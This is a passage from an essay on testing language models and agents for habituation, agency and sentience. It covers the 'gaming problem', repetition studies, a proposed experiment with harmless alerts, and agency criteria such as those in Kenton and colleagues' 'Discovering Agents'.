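Language models raise a difficulty that *Stentor* and the capacitor circuit do not, because they learn from text that people wrote. The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch call it the gaming problem. In YFile (2023), they define gaming as a non-sentient system using human-generated training data to mimic behaviour likely to persuade people that it is sentient. Built In's *Testing for Sentience in AI* compares this to a company that knows what customers take as evidence of concern for the environment and fakes that evidence. Gaming, however, does not require anyone to intend deception.

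Andrews and Birch would not drop precautions for a computer that reproduced the functional organisation of an animal's brain just because it was made of silicon. But they argue that language models work in a completely different way and are trained on the behaviour that we would otherwise use as evidence.

Human writing contains many accounts of habituation, such as people who stop noticing a noise, so a language model that receives the same message thirty times may imitate them and give shorter and shorter replies. The earlier messages do cause this decline, but the imitation undermines any further inference, such as that the model is bored. Training on human text makes systems without minds more likely to pass the test, so a pass is weaker evidence of a mind.

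Training can also hide a decline in response. If a company trains its model to answer every message fully and politely, even when the same message is repeated, the thirtieth reply will look like the first.

### Where the past is kept

Whether "the AI" habituates depends on what exactly the experimenter tests.

| Level | What can carry the past | What erases it |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Heat, stored intermediate results | Cooling, clearing the store |
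| Model with fixed weights | Nothing that happens after training | Nothing to erase |
| Model within one conversation | The transcript | A new conversation |
| Agent with stored notes | The transcript and the notes | A new conversation and deleted notes |

A chip that overheats slows down, then speeds up again as it cools. The number of words it produces per second therefore falls and recovers, much as a tired muscle's force does, but the words themselves do not change.

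A model's weights are the numbers, adjusted in training, that determine how it turns input into output. Developers normally don't change them while people use the model. If a thousand people each open a new conversation with the same message, the thousandth gets a reply drawn from the same probabilities as the first, because the earlier conversations didn't change the weights.

Within a conversation, a language model's output depends on earlier messages because the software gives them to the model along with each new one. *Large Language Models as Model Organisms for Human Associative Learning* (2025) repeatedly presented models with the same pairs of tokens, and the models came to predict the second token from the first without any change in their weights.

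This kind of memory does not fade by itself. Most language models are transformers, which can look up any earlier part of the transcript directly. Smart and colleagues point out that a transformer's dependence on its context does not decay with distance, whereas the leaky integrator recovers because its memory fades. Ono Filho's models often repeated their earlier text. When the experimenter inserted four sentences in rotation, one every 150 to 300 tokens, 65 to 80 per cent of the passages that followed an insertion were mostly word-for-word copies of what the model had already written.

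A transformer can therefore show decline easily, but recovery needs some other cause. New text may make the old messages less relevant, or the software may delete or shorten old text when the transcript grows too long. Smart and colleagues contrast transformers with state-space models, a newer design that keeps a running summary of its input and can adjust how quickly it decays. State-space models are closer to the habituating circuit. Some recent models combine both designs.

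An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a file editor or a web browser. *What Do LLMs Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2026) contrasts "stateless" early language models with agents that have feedback loops and memory. If an agent writes "disk alerts are harmless" in a file and reads it the next morning, it will probably ignore disk alerts from the start. Anyone can delete the note, which restores the response at once, or copy it to an agent that has never seen an alert.

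### Studies of repetition in language models

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of both decline and recovery in a language model or an agent, though several studies come close.

Wang (2026), in *When More Becomes Less*, repeated a word up to 30 times in a prompt and measured how likely 13 models were to produce it next. In a gap inside a new sentence, the probability rose at first and then fell. For Qwen2.5-14B, it was 22 per cent after three copies and 6.5 per cent after thirty. In a check on three of the models, the probability directly after the repeated words rose until about 20 copies, then levelled off.

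Wang's main statistic makes the fall look more universal than it is. For each word, it subtracts the probability at 30 copies from the highest probability at any number of copies, including 30. A word whose probability only rises scores zero, the lowest possible score, so the average is positive if any word ends below its peak. SmolLM2-1.7B scored 0.138 even though its average curve was still rising at 30 copies. The average curves are better evidence, and they peaked before 30 copies in the other 12 models.

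As with the simulated ecosystem, whether the result resembles sensitization or habituation depends on the measure, and neither label fits well. In the four models that Wang examined more closely, the word's probability was below 0.1 per cent with no copies and 4 to 26 per cent after thirty, so repetition still made the word much more likely overall. Neither of the two main measurements includes a rest, and Wang does not claim that anything in the models tires.

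In *ImplicitMemBench*, Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on 300 items, each with a learning phase, a distraction and a test that scores only the first attempt. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 65.3 per cent. The researchers left out non-associative learning, the category that includes habituation and sensitization, because they considered it less relevant to agents' decisions.

The study's conditioning items pair a cue, such as the name of a software tool, with a failure. The cue returns after some unrelated dialogue, and the model passes if its first action avoids the failure. A model that had become cautious about everything would also pass, which would be another case of pseudoconditioning. General caution was probably rare, though, since the models scored only 17.6 per cent on learning to hold back from an action, compared with 75 per cent on learning a preference. The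 study tested models such as GPT-5, and newer ones may do better.

The closest result to sensitization comes from a study by Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders, which *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) cites as evidence that repeated rejection worsens a model's performance on tasks. To call this sensitization, we would want evidence that each further rejection lowers performance more than the last, and a comparison with equally long runs of neutral messages. The model could plausibly be imitating human writing, in which poor work often follows a string of rejections.

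Fortune (2026) describes "human-like levels of addiction" in models that could repeatedly choose between several options, one of which delivered a "euphoric" stimulus. A model that returns to an option because of the stimulus that followed it has linked an action to a consequence, so its behavior is not sensitization.

### An experiment with harmless alerts

A direct test would be inexpensive. An agent could check a long list of invoices, one at a time, while a program adds the line "Backup disk 70% full" to the transcript after every fifth invoice, 20 times in all. Each time, the agent could carry on or open a log, where it would read that no action is necessary. The measured response would be opening the log before the next invoice. As with the gel, the researchers would preregister how large a change has to be to count, then run the task 100 times.

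The rest period needs more thought for an artificial agent than for an animal. If the researchers pause the program for an hour and add no text, a model with fixed weights receives the same input afterwards, so its response cannot recover. If they start a new conversation, the response of an agent without notes must recover fully, because the alerts are no longer in its input. The outcome is uncertain only if the rest takes place within the conversation, so the main test uses 100 invoices without alerts as the rest period.

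For the novel alert, the researchers choose a message that fresh agents check as often as the disk alert, perhaps "New printer connected". After the twentieth disk alert, they save each transcript and continue it in two separate ways, which is impossible with a cell. One continuation has the novel alert followed by the disk alert again, and the other has the rest period. Both results then come from the same run, and neither test affects the other.

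The experiment needs several controls:

- Untreated runs receive their first disk alert only after 100 or 200 invoices, in case agents check less as a transcript grows longer.
- In another group the log opens but is blank. If the response falls only when the log says that all is well, the agent is using what it read, which goes beyond habituation.
- A further group gets the alert as a meaningless code, such as "K7 status 4", which gives the model less to imitate. In a separate conversation, the researchers also ask the model to predict how an agent would react to 20 such alerts. If the prediction matches the real curve, they cannot exclude imitation.
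- A short script serves as the reference system. It opens the log for the first three copies of any alert, ignores later copies, and starts again after 50 invoices without one.

Some possible results follow, given as the percentage of runs in which the agent opens the log. The figure for the first alert is 90 per cent in each case.

| Twentieth disk alert | Novel alert | Disk alert after the rest | Untreated runs, first alert | Verdict |
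|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | No habituation. The agent may have good reason to check every time. |
| 30 | 32 | 31 | 33 | No habituation. Agents check less in long transcripts, whatever came before. |
| 30 | 33 | 82 | 90 | No habituation under the rule. The agent has stopped checking alerts in general, for a while. |
| 30 | 88 | 32 | 90 | A specific decline without recovery, as one might expect from a transformer that keeps the whole transcript. |
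| 30 | 88 | 82 | 90 | Habituation within a conversation. |

The last result would show that the system's response to an alert depends on earlier alerts of the same kind and that this dependence wears off. It would not show that the model caused the recovery, because the software may have dropped the early alerts from the transcript during the rest. The researchers should therefore repeat the test with the full transcript in place. The result also would not be evidence of boredom or experience, since the reference script scores 0, 100, 100 and 100 and passes every part of the rule.

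A second series with 20 invoices between alerts would show what the decline depends on. If only the number of alerts in the transcript matters, the spacing should make no difference. If the software keeps only the last 50 invoices, the model's input will contain about ten alerts on the faster schedule and two or three on the slower one, so the faster schedule should produce the deeper decline.

The 100 runs are less independent than 100 cells because they all come from one model and differ mainly in which tokens the software picks at random. They are like 100 tests of one animal whose memory the experimenter wipes before each test. Researchers would need to test other models, tasks and wordings to draw conclusions about agents in general. They should also end some runs with the message "Backup disk 99% full, backups failing", because ignoring it would be dangerous whether or not the behavior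 counts as habituation.

### Tests made for artificial agency

An agent that passed the alert test might still be only reacting. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a criterion that tests for agency directly: agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently.

Their example is a mouse on the middle one of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it reaches the square it chose with probability p = 0.75 and slips to the opposite one otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. Going right gets the cheese with probability

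pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70,

and going left with probability 0.30. If the experimenter moves the cheese so that q is 0.1, these two figures swap. They also swap if the cheese stays where it was but the ice gets so bad that p is 0.25. A mouse that knows about the change and now goes left is choosing its direction because of where it leads. A rock that happens to block a pipe does not adapt when the pipe gets wider, so it is not an agent, however well it fitted before.

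A thermostat fails the test because, if someone replaces the heater with a cooler, it still switches the cooler on whenever the room is cold. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. Similarly, they count the process of training a program by reinforcement learning, in which rewards shape behaviour, as an agent, but generally not the finished program with frozen weights.

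A language model in a conversation is harder to classify, because it can react to results that appear in the transcript. In *Prompt Carefully! ChatGPT Displays Rule-Based Insensitivity to Contingencies*, four leading models of January 2026 repeatedly chose one of two opponents at rock–paper–scissors. The better choice won 70 per cent of the time for 40 rounds, and then the other opponent became the better choice for the next 40. The study also varied whether the prompt contained a rule, and its main finding was "rule-based insensitivity to contingencies". Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty*, likewise report that models adapt rigidly when the values of their options change.

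These results do not show that the models lack agency. People who follow a rule are also slow to notice when it stops working, yet we still consider them agents. In a stronger test, the experimenter would tell the model that the effects of its actions had changed, since Kenton and colleagues require adaptation only when the system is aware of the change.

The alert experiment could include a version of this test. In one group, opening the log would stop the alerts for the next 50 invoices. Each agent in a second group would be paired with one in the first and receive alerts at the same points as its partner, whatever it did. If the first group came to open the log more often than the second, its agents would be responding to the effect of their action, as in the paired experiment proposed for *Stentor*.

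Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that whether their method finds an agent depends on which variables the researcher includes. MacDermott and colleagues (2024) press this objection in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* with two versions of essentially the same causal model. Kenton's method finds an agent only in the version with extra variables for the mechanisms. MacDermott's measure instead depends on how well one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a given goal. This makes goal-directedness a matter of degree and brings the method closer to Dennett's intentional stance.

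A system may also fail to reach a goal because it lacks the ability, even if it tries as hard as it can. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore uses subtasks to estimate what a model is able to do, then checks how far it uses those abilities in the full task. For example, a model would score low if it can measure a block accurately by averaging ten readings but takes only one reading when the measurement is part of a longer task. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) changes the agent's environment and also examines its internal representations.

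Philosophers have proposed broader accounts. Patrick Butlin argues that systems which learn from reward meet plausible conditions for minimal agency, and that those which also use a model of their environment to look ahead can act for reasons. Leonard Dung prefers a profile to a single verdict on whether a system is an agent. The profile describes how goal-directed and autonomous the system is, how directly it can affect the world, and whether it can plan far ahead and act for reasons. An AI system that checks invoices might score well on planning but poorly on autonomy, because a user sets its task. It would not count as an agent on Barandiaran and colleagues' account, because its continued existence does not depend on the invoices.

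None of these accounts requires habituation. They also mostly cover systems that already have a task, which leaves out what a system would start doing by itself. Szeider gave six models no task, in 18 runs of ten cycles each, and replied only when an agent asked something. The models produced the content of these runs, but they would have done nothing without the loop a researcher wrote to keep calling them. Szeider's claim in the slides that whatever emerges comes from the model is therefore true only of the content.

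### Looking at architecture

Questions about experience need yet another kind of evidence, and companies already disagree about them. Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?* reports that in October 2026 Anthropic banned sustained and needless cruelty towards its models, while calling their moral status highly uncertain. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, argues that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer.

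The indicator method, which Butlin and colleagues set out in 2025, starts from scientific theories of consciousness rather than behaviour. Researchers list the features that are important in each theory, such as a global workspace, and check whether an AI system has them. The more features it has, the more seriously they take the possibility that it is conscious. Some theories are easy to satisfy in trivial ways, which is a problem for this method too, but a model cannot acquire a workspace just by writing like someone who has one.

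However, it might acquire one during training without any engineer planning it. Built In's article says that a language model that had implicitly learned to recreate such features should count as a candidate for sentience. It adds that researchers can't reliably tell which algorithms a model has learned because they lack the necessary access to its inner workings.
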